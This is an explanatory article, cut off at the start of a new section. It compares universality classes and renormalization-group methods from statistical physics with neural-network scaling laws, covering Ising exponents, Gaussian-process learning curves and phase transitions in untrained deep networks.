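# Universality classes as a model for the behavior of large neural networks across architectures

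## What a universality class is, and what it would mean for neural networks

In statistical physics, a universality class is a set of systems that differ in detail but share exponents, the numbers that set how fast large-scale properties change near a critical point. Simple fluids and certain magnets belong to the same class, even though molecules move freely in a fluid and atoms stay in fixed places in a magnet. The renormalization group (RG) explains why they share exponents. This procedure repeatedly averages out fine detail, rescales what is left and tracks how the description changes. Most differences between the fluid and the magnet disappear in the process, and both reach the same fixed point, a description that further averaging and rescaling do not change.

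Machine-learning researchers have applied this idea to artificial neural networks. As large networks grow, their error tends to fall along similar curves even when their designs differ, and separately trained networks often end up similar internally. If universality in the physicists' sense were the reason, a researcher could predict much about a large model without examining its internals. The physics comes first here because the term has a precise meaning in that field and a record of successful predictions.

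### Critical points and their exponents

Liquid and vapor ordinarily have different densities. In the nineteenth century, Andrews found the critical point of carbon dioxide, the pressure and temperature at which its liquid and vapor become indistinguishable. Thirty years later, Pierre Curie studied the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism and noticed a resemblance to the critical point of a fluid, as Pelissetto and Vicari (2002) recount in their review, *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*.

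To compare the two transitions, physicists use an order parameter, a quantity that vanishes on one side of the transition and not on the other. For a magnet it is the magnetization. For a fluid it is the density minus the density at the critical point. Write t = (T − T_c)/T_c for the distance from the critical temperature T_c, as a fraction of it. Just below T_c the order parameter M follows a power law,

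M ≈ M₀ (−t)^β.

The critical exponent β sets how quickly the order fades as the system warms towards T_c, and the amplitude M₀ sets the order's overall size. Other exponents describe other quantities in the same way. For example, ν sets how quickly the correlation length (roughly the distance over which one part of the system influences another) grows as the system approaches the critical point, where that length becomes infinite.

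The standard model of such a transition is the Ising model. Each site of a regular grid has a spin that points up or down, and each pair of neighboring spins that agree lowers the energy. If "up" means "occupied by a molecule" and "down" means "empty", the same equations describe a gas on a grid. Although this is a crude picture of a real fluid, the three-dimensional Ising model and real fluids both have β ≈ 0.326.

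The evidence for that number is unusually good. Pelissetto and Vicari combined the theoretical estimates available in 2002 into β = 0.3265 ± 0.0003. The measured values they collected run from 0.324 to 0.341 for liquid-vapor transitions and from about 0.315 to 0.34 for uniaxial magnets, whose spins line up along a single axis. The experiments are much less accurate than the theory, and a few disagree with it by more than their stated errors. Theorists have since narrowed the value further. *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model* (Shapoval, Honchar and colleagues, 2026) lists the best current values for ν and a related exponent η, which imply β ≈ 0.3264 because β = ν(1 + η)/2 in three dimensions. Helium is perhaps the most striking member of the class, because quantum mechanics shapes its behavior as a liquid, yet helium-3 and helium-4 share their critical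 exponents with water (*Quantum phase transitions*).

Despite this wide agreement, the exponent β is not the same for all systems. In the two-dimensional Ising model, β = 1/8. Lars Onsager announced this result in 1948, and Chen-Ning Yang published the first derivation in 1952. Mean-field theory, an older approximation in which each spin responds to the average of all the others, gives β = 1/2 in every dimension. These differences are easy to see in a measurement. When a system is brought ten times closer to its critical temperature, the order parameter shrinks by a factor of 1.3 in the two-dimensional Ising class, 2.1 in the three-dimensional one and 3.2 in mean-field theory.

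Experimenters have also tested the two-dimensional case. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) describes how a group of physicists measured β = 0.13 ± 0.02 in a film of iron one atomic layer thick on a tungsten crystal. The iron differed from the Ising model in several ways. For example, its magnetism was not fully localized on individual atoms, and the film had imperfections, but these differences did not measurably change the exponent.

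### What the class settles and what it leaves open

A system's universality class depends on the dimension of space, the symmetry of the order parameter and the range of the forces. Symmetry matters because spins that can only point up or down, as in the Ising class, order differently from spins that can point anywhere in a plane. The superfluid transition of helium-4 is in the same class as the planar spins, so its exponents differ from the Ising ones. The forces between magnetic dipoles have a long enough range to take some rare-earth magnets out of the Ising class, even though their spins have the right symmetry. The class does not depend on whether the forces are electric or magnetic in origin.

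The critical temperature, by contrast, varies widely between materials. It also depends on details that don't affect the exponents, such as whether the grid is square or triangular. Amplitudes like M₀ vary from system to system too, although certain ratios of amplitudes are universal. One such ratio compares how strongly the two-dimensional magnet responds to a field above and below T_c. The predicted value is 37.7, and the value measured in the iron film is 40 ± 10.

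The power laws hold only near the critical point, and the size of that range differs between systems. Ionic fluids were a long-standing puzzle because some of them appeared to follow mean-field exponents. According to Pelissetto and Vicari, physicists now agree that all ionic fluids belong to the Ising class, but that the range in which they show Ising behavior can be extremely small. Experimenters who fitted an exponent outside that range got a clear value that matched the wrong class.

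### One renormalization calculation in full

The reason so much detail drops out is easiest to see in a case without magnets, where the whole calculation takes a few lines. Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025) set out the calculation in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*.

One RG step on a random quantity X, such as the error in a single measurement, adds two independent copies of X and divides the sum by √2. The addition is the coarse-graining, because the two terms can't be recovered from the sum alone. The division is the rescaling, which restores the original spread so that the result can be compared with X. The next step does the same to the result.

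Cumulants are a convenient way to track how the distribution of X changes. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth compares the weight of its tails with that of a Gaussian, or bell curve. In general, the n-th cumulant κ_n is the coefficient of sⁿ/n! in the expansion of log E[exp(sX)], where E denotes the average.

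Two facts then do all the work. For independent copies X and X′, the average of exp(s(X + X′)) is the product of the two separate averages, so the logarithms add and every cumulant doubles. Dividing the variable by √2 replaces s with s/√2, which multiplies the n-th cumulant by 2^(−n/2). One full step therefore gives

κ_n → 2^(1 − n/2) κ_n.

| Cumulant | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps | Effect of the step |
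|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (n = 1) | 1.41 | 32 | grows: relevant |
| Variance (n = 2) | 1 | 1 | stays the same: marginal |
| Third (n = 3) | 0.71 | 0.031 | shrinks: irrelevant |
| Fourth (n = 4) | 0.5 | 0.001 | shrinks: irrelevant |

A fair coin that scores +1 or −1 and the waiting time for a random event have very different distributions. The coin's distribution is symmetric and has only two outcomes, with variance 1 and fourth cumulant −2. The waiting time, measured from its average with the average wait set to 1, has a continuous and strongly lopsided distribution, with variance 1, third cumulant 2 and fourth cumulant 6. Ten steps combine 1,024 copies of each. The coin's fourth cumulant is then −0.002, and the waiting time's third and fourth are 0.06 and 0.006. Both distributions are now nearly Gaussian, because a Gaussian is the distribution whose cumulants beyond the second are all zero.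 This is the central limit theorem, and the Gaussian with mean zero is the fixed point.

A perturbation is any change to a system. It is relevant if its effect grows under coarse-graining and irrelevant if its effect shrinks. Lopsidedness is irrelevant here, but the mean is relevant, since a leftover mean of 0.01 grows to about 10 after twenty steps. One has to remove it by hand to reach the fixed point, just as an experimenter has to set the temperature of a magnet precisely to reach the critical point. The variance determines which Gaussian one reaches. *Renormalization Group on Wiener Space* (2026) expresses the same result as the stability of the Gaussian fixed point under any small perturbation that preserves total probability and the first two moments.

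An "irrelevant" property can still have a visible effect. The third cumulant shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of copies, so the sum of a modest number of copies of a very lopsided quantity still has a lopsided distribution.

The argument requires finite variance, which some distributions lack because their tails are too heavy. The Cauchy distribution is the textbook example. The average of two independent Cauchy draws has exactly the same distribution as a single draw, so repeated averaging never brings it into the Gaussian class. To keep the distribution fixed, the sum of the two draws must be divided by 2, because dividing by √2 makes the distribution wider at every step. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues, 2010) changes the rescaling in this way and obtains a different family of fixed points, the Lévy stable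 laws. *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* notes that all stable laws except the Gaussian have infinite variance.

### From independent copies to interacting spins

The spins in a magnet are not independent. Near the critical point, they line up over longer and longer distances, so the total over a block of spins fluctuates more than a total of independent terms would. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) works through a simplified magnet of this kind. Its block totals need a different divisor than totals of independent terms do, and the limiting distribution is not Gaussian for part of the model's range.

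The procedure is otherwise the same. Leo Kadanoff proposed replacing each block of spins with a single spin, and Kenneth Wilson turned the proposal into a general method of calculation. If the blocks are ℓ spins across, one step near a fixed point multiplies each perturbation by ℓ^y, where y depends on the perturbation. A perturbation is relevant if y is positive and irrelevant if y is negative. The cumulants fit this pattern, with ℓ = 2 and y = 1 − n/2. Fluids and magnets of the Ising type have just two relevant perturbations, the temperature and the magnetic field (or its counterpart in a fluid), and infinitely many irrelevant ones.

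The exponent β follows in two lines. Let y_t belong to the temperature, y_h to the field, and let d be the dimension of space. With no field applied, the magnetization at two different scales obeys

M(t) = ℓ^(y_h − d) M(ℓ^(y_t) t).

Nothing restricts ℓ, so we can choose it to make ℓ^(y_t)|t| equal to 1. Then M is proportional to |t|^β, with β = (d − y_h)/y_t. Pelissetto and Vicari cite computer simulations of the three-dimensional Ising model that give y_t = 1.588 and y_h = 2.482, so β = 0.518/1.588 ≈ 0.326.

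That calculation uses no property of the material. Both y values are properties of the fixed point, so every system that flows to it has the same values. The amplitude M₀ depends on where the system started, so it differs between a fluid and a magnet.

### Networks and their scaling laws

An artificial neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters. In the simplest kind, units called neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights and biases are the parameters. The network's architecture is the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the pattern of connections between them. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer.

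Training begins from random parameters. A program runs the network on examples, computes a loss that measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next word, averaged over a large amount of text. The training loss is measured on the examples used for the adjustments, and the test loss is measured on examples held back. The random seed is the number that fixes the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Training the same architecture on the same data with a different seed produces different final parameters.

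A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. A common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become. The exponents a and b set how fast the other two terms fall, and the coefficients A and B set their level.

In the analogy with a magnet, the exponents a and b would correspond to β, and the coefficients to M₀. Two architectures would need equal exponents to be in the same class, but their coefficients could differ as freely as the critical temperatures of two magnets.

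That freedom allows differences that matter a great deal in practice. Suppose two architectures share a = 0.3, but one has twice the coefficient A of the other. At every size, the worse architecture then needs about ten times as many parameters to bring the term A/N^a down to the same value, since 2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10. A physicist would still call their behavior universal, even though the hardware for the worse one would cost much more.

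Small differences in exponents are hard to detect. If a = 0.30 for one architecture and a = 0.35 for another, growing both a thousandfold changes the ratio between their two terms by a factor of only 1.4. The fit also has to separate these terms from E, and a small error in E causes an error in the estimated exponent. For comparison, the measurements on the iron film followed the predicted curve over 18 orders of magnitude in one rescaled variable and almost 32 in the other. No series of trained networks spans a range close to that, so a claim that two fitted exponents are the same needs error bars.

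### Insensitivity and recurrence

"Universality" can refer to two different claims about neural networks. The first, insensitivity, is that networks with different internal workings follow the same large-scale law. The second, recurrence, is that the internal workings themselves turn out the same, for example that two networks trained separately on photographs both develop a detector for curved edges.

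In physics, universality means that a system's large-scale behavior is insensitive to its microscopic details. Water and a magnet can behave alike near their critical points even though water contains no spins. The renormalization group argument for universality lets the microscopic arrangement vary, so it gives no reason to expect the same internal structures to recur across neural networks. Any such recurrence would need a separate explanation. Networks might have similar internal structures because they learned from similar data, or because only a few good solutions exist.

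Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other. Two architectures could have identical scaling exponents and nothing in common internally, or they could share most of their internal machinery while their losses fall at different rates. Insensitivity suggests that researchers can forecast the loss without examining a network's internals. Recurrence gives them a reason to examine those internals, because what they learn from one network would carry over to the next.

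Which claim a given finding supports depends on what counts as "inside", and here a network is more complicated than a magnet. A magnet has an obvious bottom level, its spins. For a network, "microstructure" can refer to several levels:

- weights and neurons, the finest level;
- features and circuits, a feature being a property of the input that the network encodes internally and a circuit a group of connected components that computes with such properties;
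- representations, the patterns of internal activations that the network assigns to whole inputs.

The network's behavior sits above all of these levels. It consists of the output on a single input and, at a higher level, the test loss, which aggregates over very many inputs. The test loss is a macroscopic quantity in the physicist's sense, unlike a single output, which may still be what a user cares about.

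Two networks can compute the same function with different weights and internal values. Ashworth and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, in which tiny networks had to learn the RG step described above: take two numbers and return their sum divided by √2. With two neurons in the middle, no nonlinear function and a symmetry condition on the weights, the network has three free weights, w₀, w₁ and w₂. It computes the right answer whenever w₀ + w₁ = 1/(√2 w₂). If w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 0, w₀ must be about 0.71. If w₁ is 5 instead, w₀ must be about −4.29. The middle neurons carry different values in these two networks, but the outputs are exactly the same.

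This insensitivity arises because many different sets of weights can describe the same function. It is unrelated to universality classes, in which details fade under repeated averaging. The two sets of middle values are also linear recombinations of each other, so whether the networks have "the same representation" depends on which differences the comparison ignores. A claim that something recurs across networks can be tested only if it states the level at which it recurs and how sameness is measured.

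### What the analogy has to supply

Similar loss curves are enough for a comparison with physics. An explanation of the physical kind needs four further ingredients.

Defining a universality class for neural networks requires a notion of scale. In a magnet, the natural choice is distance. A network has several candidates, including the number of parameters, the amount of data, the depth of a layer and the fineness of the patterns in the data. These are not interchangeable, so an averaging procedure that runs from layer to layer does not necessarily explain how the loss changes when someone trains a larger model.

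The next step is coarse-graining, which must turn one description into another of the same kind so that it can be repeated. For the random variables above, this meant combining more copies. A similar step works for very wide layers before training, where each neuron sums many independent contributions, and theorists have derived classes for simplified networks from that starting point. Training then makes the weights depend on one another, and the ordinary central limit theorem did not apply to the magnet because of this kind of dependence.

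The third ingredient is a fixed point from which the exponents follow. A straight line on a logarithmic plot of loss against size doesn't establish that there is one, because the power law could have another source, such as the statistics of the training data. In the Ising case, β follows from y_t and y_h, and anyone can compare it with an experiment that wasn't used in the calculation.

The last requirement, and probably the hardest to meet, is a list of relevant perturbations drawn up in advance. A physicist who knows that a film is two-dimensional, with short-range forces and up-down symmetry, knows its exponent before measuring anything. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* describes the predicted value as "Not another number close to 0.125, but exactly 0.125!", though it concedes that real materials do not always have the symmetry they are supposed to have. For networks,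 the list would separate changes of data, architecture, training method and loss function that alter a and b from those that alter only A and B. Without the list, two architectures would be put in the same class if their exponents were equal and in different classes if they were not, so no measurement could count against the idea. A list drawn up in advance would predict which architectures should have equal exponents, so a single pair of well-measured exponents could count against it.

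## Universality classes derived for simplified networks

Physicists have derived exponents from descriptions of two kinds of simplified network. Some calculate how fast a very wide network's error falls as it learns from more examples. Others track a signal from layer to layer in an untrained network.

### A wide network as a Gaussian process

When a network has random weights and one layer of neurons between its input and its output, its output on any input is a sum with one contribution per neuron. If there are very many neurons, the central limit theorem makes the outputs on any set of inputs jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its mean here is zero, so the kernel K(x, x′) describes it completely. The kernel is the product of the outputs on x and x′, averaged over the random weights.

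Each eigenmode of a kernel is a pattern of outputs over the whole range of inputs. A random network's output is a sum of these patterns, each multiplied by an independent random coefficient. The eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of pattern k's coefficient. The modes are numbered in order of decreasing eigenvalue, so random networks produce pattern k = 1 most strongly.

Training in this theory is a noisy form of gradient descent. Each step lowers the squared error a little, pulls the weights slightly towards zero and adds random noise, and the process continues until the distribution of the weights settles. Let P be the number of examples, κ a constant that sets the noise level, and y_k the amount of pattern k in the target function. After training, the average error in mode k is

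y_k / (1 + Pλ_k/κ).

When Pλ_k/κ is much larger than 1, the network has learned mode k almost completely. When the ratio is much smaller than 1, nearly all of y_k remains as error, as if the network had seen no data.

The power law enters as an assumption about the eigenvalues and the target:

λ_k = k^(−1−α) and y_k² = k^(−1−β), with α and β positive.

This β describes the target function and has nothing to do with the critical exponent β of a magnet. The assumption about the eigenvalues has some support, since those of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, fall off roughly as a power law. It puts the boundary between learned and unlearned modes at

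k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

For example, if α = β = κ = 1, then k_P is the square root of P, so 10,000 examples reach mode 100.

| Mode | Share of the mode still unlearned, 10,000 examples | Share still unlearned, 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

With a hundred times more data, mode 1,000 is where mode 100 was before, so the curve keeps its shape but shifts by a factor of ten. Renormalization group methods use this kind of self-similarity.

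Most of the remaining error comes from modes near and above k_P. The sum of y_k² over modes above k_P is about k_P^(−β)/β, so the error falls roughly as P^(−β/(1+α)). In the example this is P^(−1/2), so a hundred times more data cuts the error tenfold.

The noise adds another term to the loss, because two networks trained the same way end up with slightly different functions. This term falls as P^(−α/(1+α)). At large P, the term that falls more slowly dominates, though in the example both exponents are 1/2.

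### Removing the modes that are too weak to learn

The algebra so far needs no renormalization, but a group of physicists has derived the same exponents with the renormalization group (RG) because it also applies to networks that are not exactly Gaussian.

Physicists describe the fine detail in a magnet as modes of high momentum. In a network, the mode number k takes the place of momentum, and the modes with high k are too weak to learn. If the modes run from 1 to Λ, one renormalization step averages over those between Λ/ℓ and Λ, then multiplies the remaining mode numbers by ℓ so that they run up to Λ again.

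In the purely Gaussian case the modes do not influence one another, so averaging over some of them leaves the others unchanged. Rescaling, however, replaces k with k/ℓ in the error formula, which turns P/κ into ℓ^(1+α) P/κ. This ratio grows at every step, so it is a relevant perturbation, and 1 + α corresponds to y_t, the temperature exponent of the magnet. The critical point corresponds to P/κ = 0, where the network has no data and no particular mode marks a boundary between learned and unlearned.

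The procedure stops at ℓ = Λ/k_P, when only learnable modes remain. The rescaled ratio is then Λ^(1+α) for any initial P. Every dataset size therefore leads to the same rescaled problem, and P appears only in the factor that converts the rescaled loss back into the original one. That factor is proportional to k_P^(−β), which again gives the exponent β/(1+α). The magnet's exponent was derived by choosing ℓ in the same way.

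### Interactions and scaling intervals

A finite-width network departs from the Gaussian process. In a linear network with one layer of N neurons, the leading correction is proportional to 1/N. It has nearly the same form as an extra penalty on the square of the total squared error, but its sign is opposite and one other term differs. The RG calculation uses the penalty, with strength U. In simulations, the physicists produced the penalty directly by penalizing the fourth power of each example's error as well as its square.

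The penalty makes the modes affect one another. Suppose the weak modes have a total squared error E and the remaining modes have e. Then (E + e)² contains the term 2Ee, which acts like extra weight on the ordinary squared error of the remaining modes. For positive U, averaging over the weak modes therefore raises the effective P/κ for the rest.

For a magnet, a single number y, the scaling dimension, determines whether a perturbation is relevant. U has no single scaling dimension because a removed mode enters the calculation both through its average error, which varies smoothly with k, and through its random fluctuation, which is correlated only with itself. The fluctuation contributes only where two factors in the penalty refer to the same mode, and this restriction removes one power of ℓ. The same term in the equations therefore has effects that grow at different rates.

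The theory therefore assigns U a range of values of y, called a scaling interval. In the simplest case, β = 1 + α, the interval runs from 2β − 1 to 2β, which is 3 to 4 when α = 1 and β = 2. In that case, each doubling of ℓ multiplies the effects proportional to U by between 8 and 16, and the effects proportional to U² by between 64 and 256.

The test can still classify the perturbation as relevant if the whole interval lies above zero, or as irrelevant if the whole interval lies below zero. If the interval includes zero, the test is inconclusive.

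The scaling interval also makes the equations for how P/κ and U change depend explicitly on how far the coarse-graining has gone. As a result, the network theory has only the Gaussian fixed point and lacks the usual kind with a nonzero U, such as the one that governs the three-dimensional Ising class.

### The Gaussian fixed point at large data

Any interaction without inverse powers of k or the eigenvalues has an interval entirely above zero. Such interactions grow under coarse-graining, so the Gaussian fixed point is unstable to them. A network with even a small U moves away from that point as more modes are removed.

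With more data, the coarse-graining reaches the learnable modes sooner. In the worked example with Λ = 10,000, a network with 10,000 examples has k_P = 100, so the coarse-graining reaches these modes at ℓ = 100. With a million examples, it reaches them at ℓ = 10, so U grows less. In this example, the corrections due to U fall as 1/P, while the main part of the error falls as 1/√P. Networks with different values of U therefore have the same exponent at large P.

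This is a weaker form of universality than that of fluids and magnets. A fluid and a magnet flow towards their common fixed point, but the networks flow away from theirs. The networks look alike at large P because the data stop the flow early, while they are still close to where they started. Particle physicists call this kind of fixed point ultraviolet.

The opposite failure is also possible. An interaction that gave extra weight to the weak modes, through inverse powers of their eigenvalues, could have an interval below zero. Its effect would then grow with more data, and the Gaussian fixed point would no longer describe the large-data limit. The theory does not rule out such interactions in real networks, although the network the physicists studied had none.

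Even when the limit is Gaussian, a network may approach it very slowly. In the group's numerical example, with α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and U = 0.05, the correction from U shrinks relative to the main part of the loss only as P^(−1/6). Halving this relative correction takes 64 times as much data, and reducing it tenfold takes a million times as much. Fitting a power law to such a curve at moderate P would give a clear exponent that was not the universal one, as happened with ionic fluids. The group warns that the deviations may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

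Simulations support part of this. The group trained a model on artificial power-law data and measured its average error in each mode. The RG prediction matched the measurements better than either the pure Gaussian formula or a simple first-order correction for U. The largest differences were around the boundary k_P, where the theory's approximations are weakest. However, the trained model was linear in its inputs, so all of its non-Gaussian behavior came from the added penalty. The plots of loss against P compare two ways of evaluating the theory and include no results from trained networks.

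### Hyperparameter transfer along one trajectory

Training a large model is expensive, so practitioners often choose its hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the noise level) on a small model and carry them over. The renormalization group (RG) suggests a rule for doing this. Two systems of different sizes behave alike on the modes they share if coarse-graining the larger one produces the smaller one. Physicists say that such systems lie on the same RG trajectory.

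The physicists tested the rule on three simulated systems. The first had 1,000 examples, κ ≈ 3.98 and U = 0.05. The second had the same κ and U but only 500 examples, and its errors were larger. The third also had 500 examples, but its κ and U came from running the flow equations from the first system's values to ℓ = 2. Its errors matched those of the 1,000-example system on the 500 modes the two systems shared.

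In the Gaussian case, the error formula depends on P and κ only through P/κ, so halving both the amount of data, P, and κ leaves the error unchanged. The flow equations give the correction due to the interaction.

The calculation does not show that half the data is usually enough, because it assumes strong regularization (a strong pull towards simple functions) and ignores random variation in which examples the dataset contains. Under these assumptions, the training loss and the test loss are equal, so overfitting cannot occur. With real data, less noise and fewer examples can easily lead to overfitting. Practitioners most want transfer from a narrow network to a wide one, and the physicists leave that case to future work.

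### What the architecture still decides

In this theory, the exponent at large P depends on α and β but not on details such as U. The exponent α comes from the kernel's eigenvalues, which depend on both the architecture and the data. Changing the activation function (the nonlinear function inside each neuron) or the pattern of connections changes the formula for K, and a different set of inputs changes the eigenvalues even if the formula stays the same. The architecture also affects β, because y_k measures the target in terms of the kernel's patterns.

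Suppose a new architecture raises α from 1 to 2 and leaves β at 1. With κ = 1, 10,000 examples reach mode 22 rather than mode 100, and the error falls as P^(−1/3) rather than P^(−1/2). Architecture therefore still matters under this form of universality. Two architectures share an exponent if their kernels give the same α and β on the same task, and otherwise generally do not.

The kernel's spectrum plays the same role here as the dimension of space does for a magnet. Predicting a loss curve would require computing that spectrum for each architecture and dataset.

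### Signals in untrained networks

The other body of work is about what happens to two different inputs as they pass through many layers of random weights. If the weights are small, the two signals become more and more alike, and a deep enough network gives nearly the same output for every input. With large weights, even similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs. Researchers call the boundary between these phases the edge of chaos. Networks initialized far from it are hard to train or generalize badly.

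*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) treats this boundary as a phase transition, with depth acting as time. The order parameter ρ is 1 minus the correlation between the two signals at a given layer. If the signals become identical, they stay identical, because they pass through the same weights in every later layer. Physicists call a state that a system can enter but not leave an absorbing state. A University of Tokyo press release about the work, *Common feature between forest fires and neural networks reveals the universal framework* (2025), gives a fire burning out as a physical example.

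For an infinitely wide, fully connected network, the behavior near the boundary follows from one equation. Let l be the layer and τ the distance of the weight scale from its critical value. Then

dρ/dl = c₁τρ − c₂ρ²,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the activation function and on where the network crosses the boundary. Above the critical value, ρ settles where the two terms cancel, at c₁τ/c₂. It is proportional to τ, so the order-parameter exponent is 1. The number of layers that ρ needs to settle is proportional to 1/|τ|, so the exponent for depth is also 1. These are the mean-field values for absorbing transitions. In a fully connected layer every neuron receives input from all the neurons before it, much as each spin in mean-field theory responds to the average of all the others.

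In convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, each neuron receives input only from nearby positions, and every position has several channels that hold different numbers computed from the same neighborhood. The exponents remain mean-field with infinitely many channels, but with a finite number, the random weights add noise to ρ. Its strength is proportional to √ρ, so it disappears when the signals coincide. This noise is a relevant perturbation, and Tamai and colleagues argue that it moves the network into the class of directed percolation. That class includes simple models of a fire or an infection, in which each active site can activate its neighbors at the next moment or die out.

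| Untrained network | Class | Order-parameter exponent | Depth exponent | Drop in ρ at the critical point over ten times as many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, infinitely wide | Mean-field | 1 | 1 | 10-fold |
| Convolutional, infinitely many channels | Mean-field | 1 | 1 | 10-fold |
| Convolutional, one-dimensional, finite channels | Directed percolation | 0.276 | 1.734 | 1.4-fold |
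| Convolutional, two-dimensional, finite channels | Directed percolation | 0.58 | 1.29 | 2.8-fold |

These assignments resemble the way physicists classify magnets more closely than the learning theory does. The range of the connections, the dimension of the layout and the presence of noise determine the class, and all three are known before the network runs.

The evidence is stronger for fully connected networks than for convolutional ones. Tamai and colleagues derived the mean-field exponents for fully connected networks mathematically. For convolutional networks with finite channels, they took the exponents from the literature on directed percolation and checked whether curves for different weight scales fell onto a single curve after rescaling. They also chose the critical weight scale that made the curves coincide. The curves matched reasonably well, with visible deviations in one dimension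 that they attribute to imperfect order in the absorbing state. Fitting the exponents too, instead of fixing them in advance, would be a harder test.

The classes also predict how wide a network has to be for a given depth. In simulations of fully connected networks with width n between 50 and 400, ρ at the critical point depends on depth l and width through the ratio l/n. For a one-dimensional convolutional network with n positions, the corresponding ratio would be l/n^1.58, so doubling n would allow about three times as many layers before the finite size affected the signal. Tamai and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not test it.

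### How much the constants matter

Tamai and colleagues also examined what the constants mean for training, and their results limit what a practitioner can learn from the exponents. They used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output on another. In an infinitely wide network under suitable training, this kernel keeps its initial value, so one can calculate the course of training in advance.

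At the critical point, the kernel depends on c₂ multiplied by the number of layers L. If c₂L is too small, the kernel hardly distinguishes between examples and training is slow. If c₂L is too large, the kernel takes one value for an example paired with itself and a third of that value for any two different examples. The network's output for a new input then hardly depends on the input, so the network generalizes badly. The universality class does not fix c₂, which is an amplitude, like M₀ for a magnet. Two networks can therefore have identical exponents and both start exactly at the critical point, yet only one may be able to learn anything useful.

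### The activation function selects the class

All the exponents in the table hold for smooth activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve through zero. Many networks instead use ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. In an infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU network, the ρ² term becomes a ρ^(3/2) term. At the critical point, ρ then falls as 1/l² rather than 1/l, so ten times as many layers reduce it a hundredfold.

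*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook that applies methods from physics to deep networks, puts activation functions in the same class if a single description of the signals fits them all after many layers. ReLU belongs to the scale-invariant class, in which doubling the input doubles the output. So does "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant (the leak) instead of setting them to zero. According to Tamai and colleagues, a leak of 0.01 changes the relevant amplitude by only 2% and a leak of about 0.27 halves it, while the exponent stays the same.

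A network can also mix activation functions from different classes. In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026), each neuron gets one of two activation functions at random, the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The network's kernel is a weighted average of the two functions' kernels, and varying p moves the network across the boundary between classes. Networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) performed best on test data when p was near the critical value that the theory predicts. This is some evidence that the transition matters after training, although both tasks are small and easy by current standards.

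Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, derives a network's universality class from the shape of its activation function near zero. His theory concerns fully connected networks with random weights and tracks q, the variance of the signals entering a layer's neurons. With finitely many neurons, q fluctuates from layer to layer, and he studies "avalanches", runs of consecutive layers in which q stays above a threshold. Near the critical point, their sizes and durations follow power-law distributions.

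The variance of the fluctuations is 2D₁q + 2D₂q². The constant D₁ comes from the linear term in the expansion of the squared activation function around zero. If D₁ dominates, avalanches have a size exponent of 3/2 and a duration exponent of 2, as in directed percolation without a spatial layout. If D₁ is zero, the logarithm of q behaves like a random walk, and the size exponent is 4/3 and the duration exponent 3/2. Long avalanches are more common in this random-walk class, because the share that lasts beyond a given number of layers falls only about threefold when that number rises tenfold, compared with tenfold in the directed-percolation class.

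The linear term vanishes for tanh, which places it in the random-walk class. The predicted values for this class, 4/3 and 3/2, are close to the 1.33 and 1.53 found in earlier simulations of tanh networks. Tamai and colleagues classify wide tanh networks as mean-field, which does not contradict this result because a network's universality class depends on the quantity being studied. They measured the difference between two signals, while the theory describes the variance of one.

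The evidence for the directed-percolation side is weaker. Ghavasieh tested it with a constructed function whose square begins 10⁻²⁰ + 0.001x + x² near zero. This expression is negative at x = −0.0005, so no real-valued activation function can have these coefficients. The simulation could still run because it used only the squared function. It confirms what the equation for q implies, but doesn't show that a usable activation function can put a network in that class.

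### The distance to a large language model

The learning theory assumes a nearly Gaussian network with weak interactions, a squared-error loss, power-law data and training that continues until the weights reach a steady distribution. Most of these assumptions are far from true of language models. Their loss is not a squared error, their training usually stops long before any steady state, and the patterns they respond to change as they learn. In the Gaussian limit, the kernel stays fixed during training, so the network does not learn new features. The interaction U accounts for some feature learning, but only as a small correction. If feature learning is a large effect in language models, an expansion around the Gaussian process may be the wrong starting point.

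Signal propagation theories mostly describe networks before training. Their calculations assume that the weights are independent, but training makes them dependent. The theories describe how signals change with depth, so they do not provide an exponent for how loss falls with parameters or data.

Transformers have skip connections, which add the input of each block of layers to its output. Tamai and colleagues point out that a skip connection can undo a collapse that happens inside a block, and compare it to a stimulus that pushes the system out of its absorbing state. They leave networks with skip connections to future work. A transformer might still have a critical point of some other kind, but the mean-field and directed percolation exponents don't carry over to it without a new derivation.

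## Competing explanations of what fixes the scaling exponents

The theories of simplified networks do not extend to trained transformers, whose loss also falls along power laws. Researchers disagree about what sets the exponents.

In some explanations, the exponents come from the data. A model trained on computer code and a model trained on novels should then generally have different exponents, and language models would not form a single universality class. In others, the exponents come from properties that nearly all current language models share, such as the function that turns their outputs into probabilities. Different data would then change only the coefficients. Liu and Gore (2026) make the strongest form of this second claim in *Neural Scaling Universality*, giving a specific number for each exponent.

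### Exponents inherited from the data

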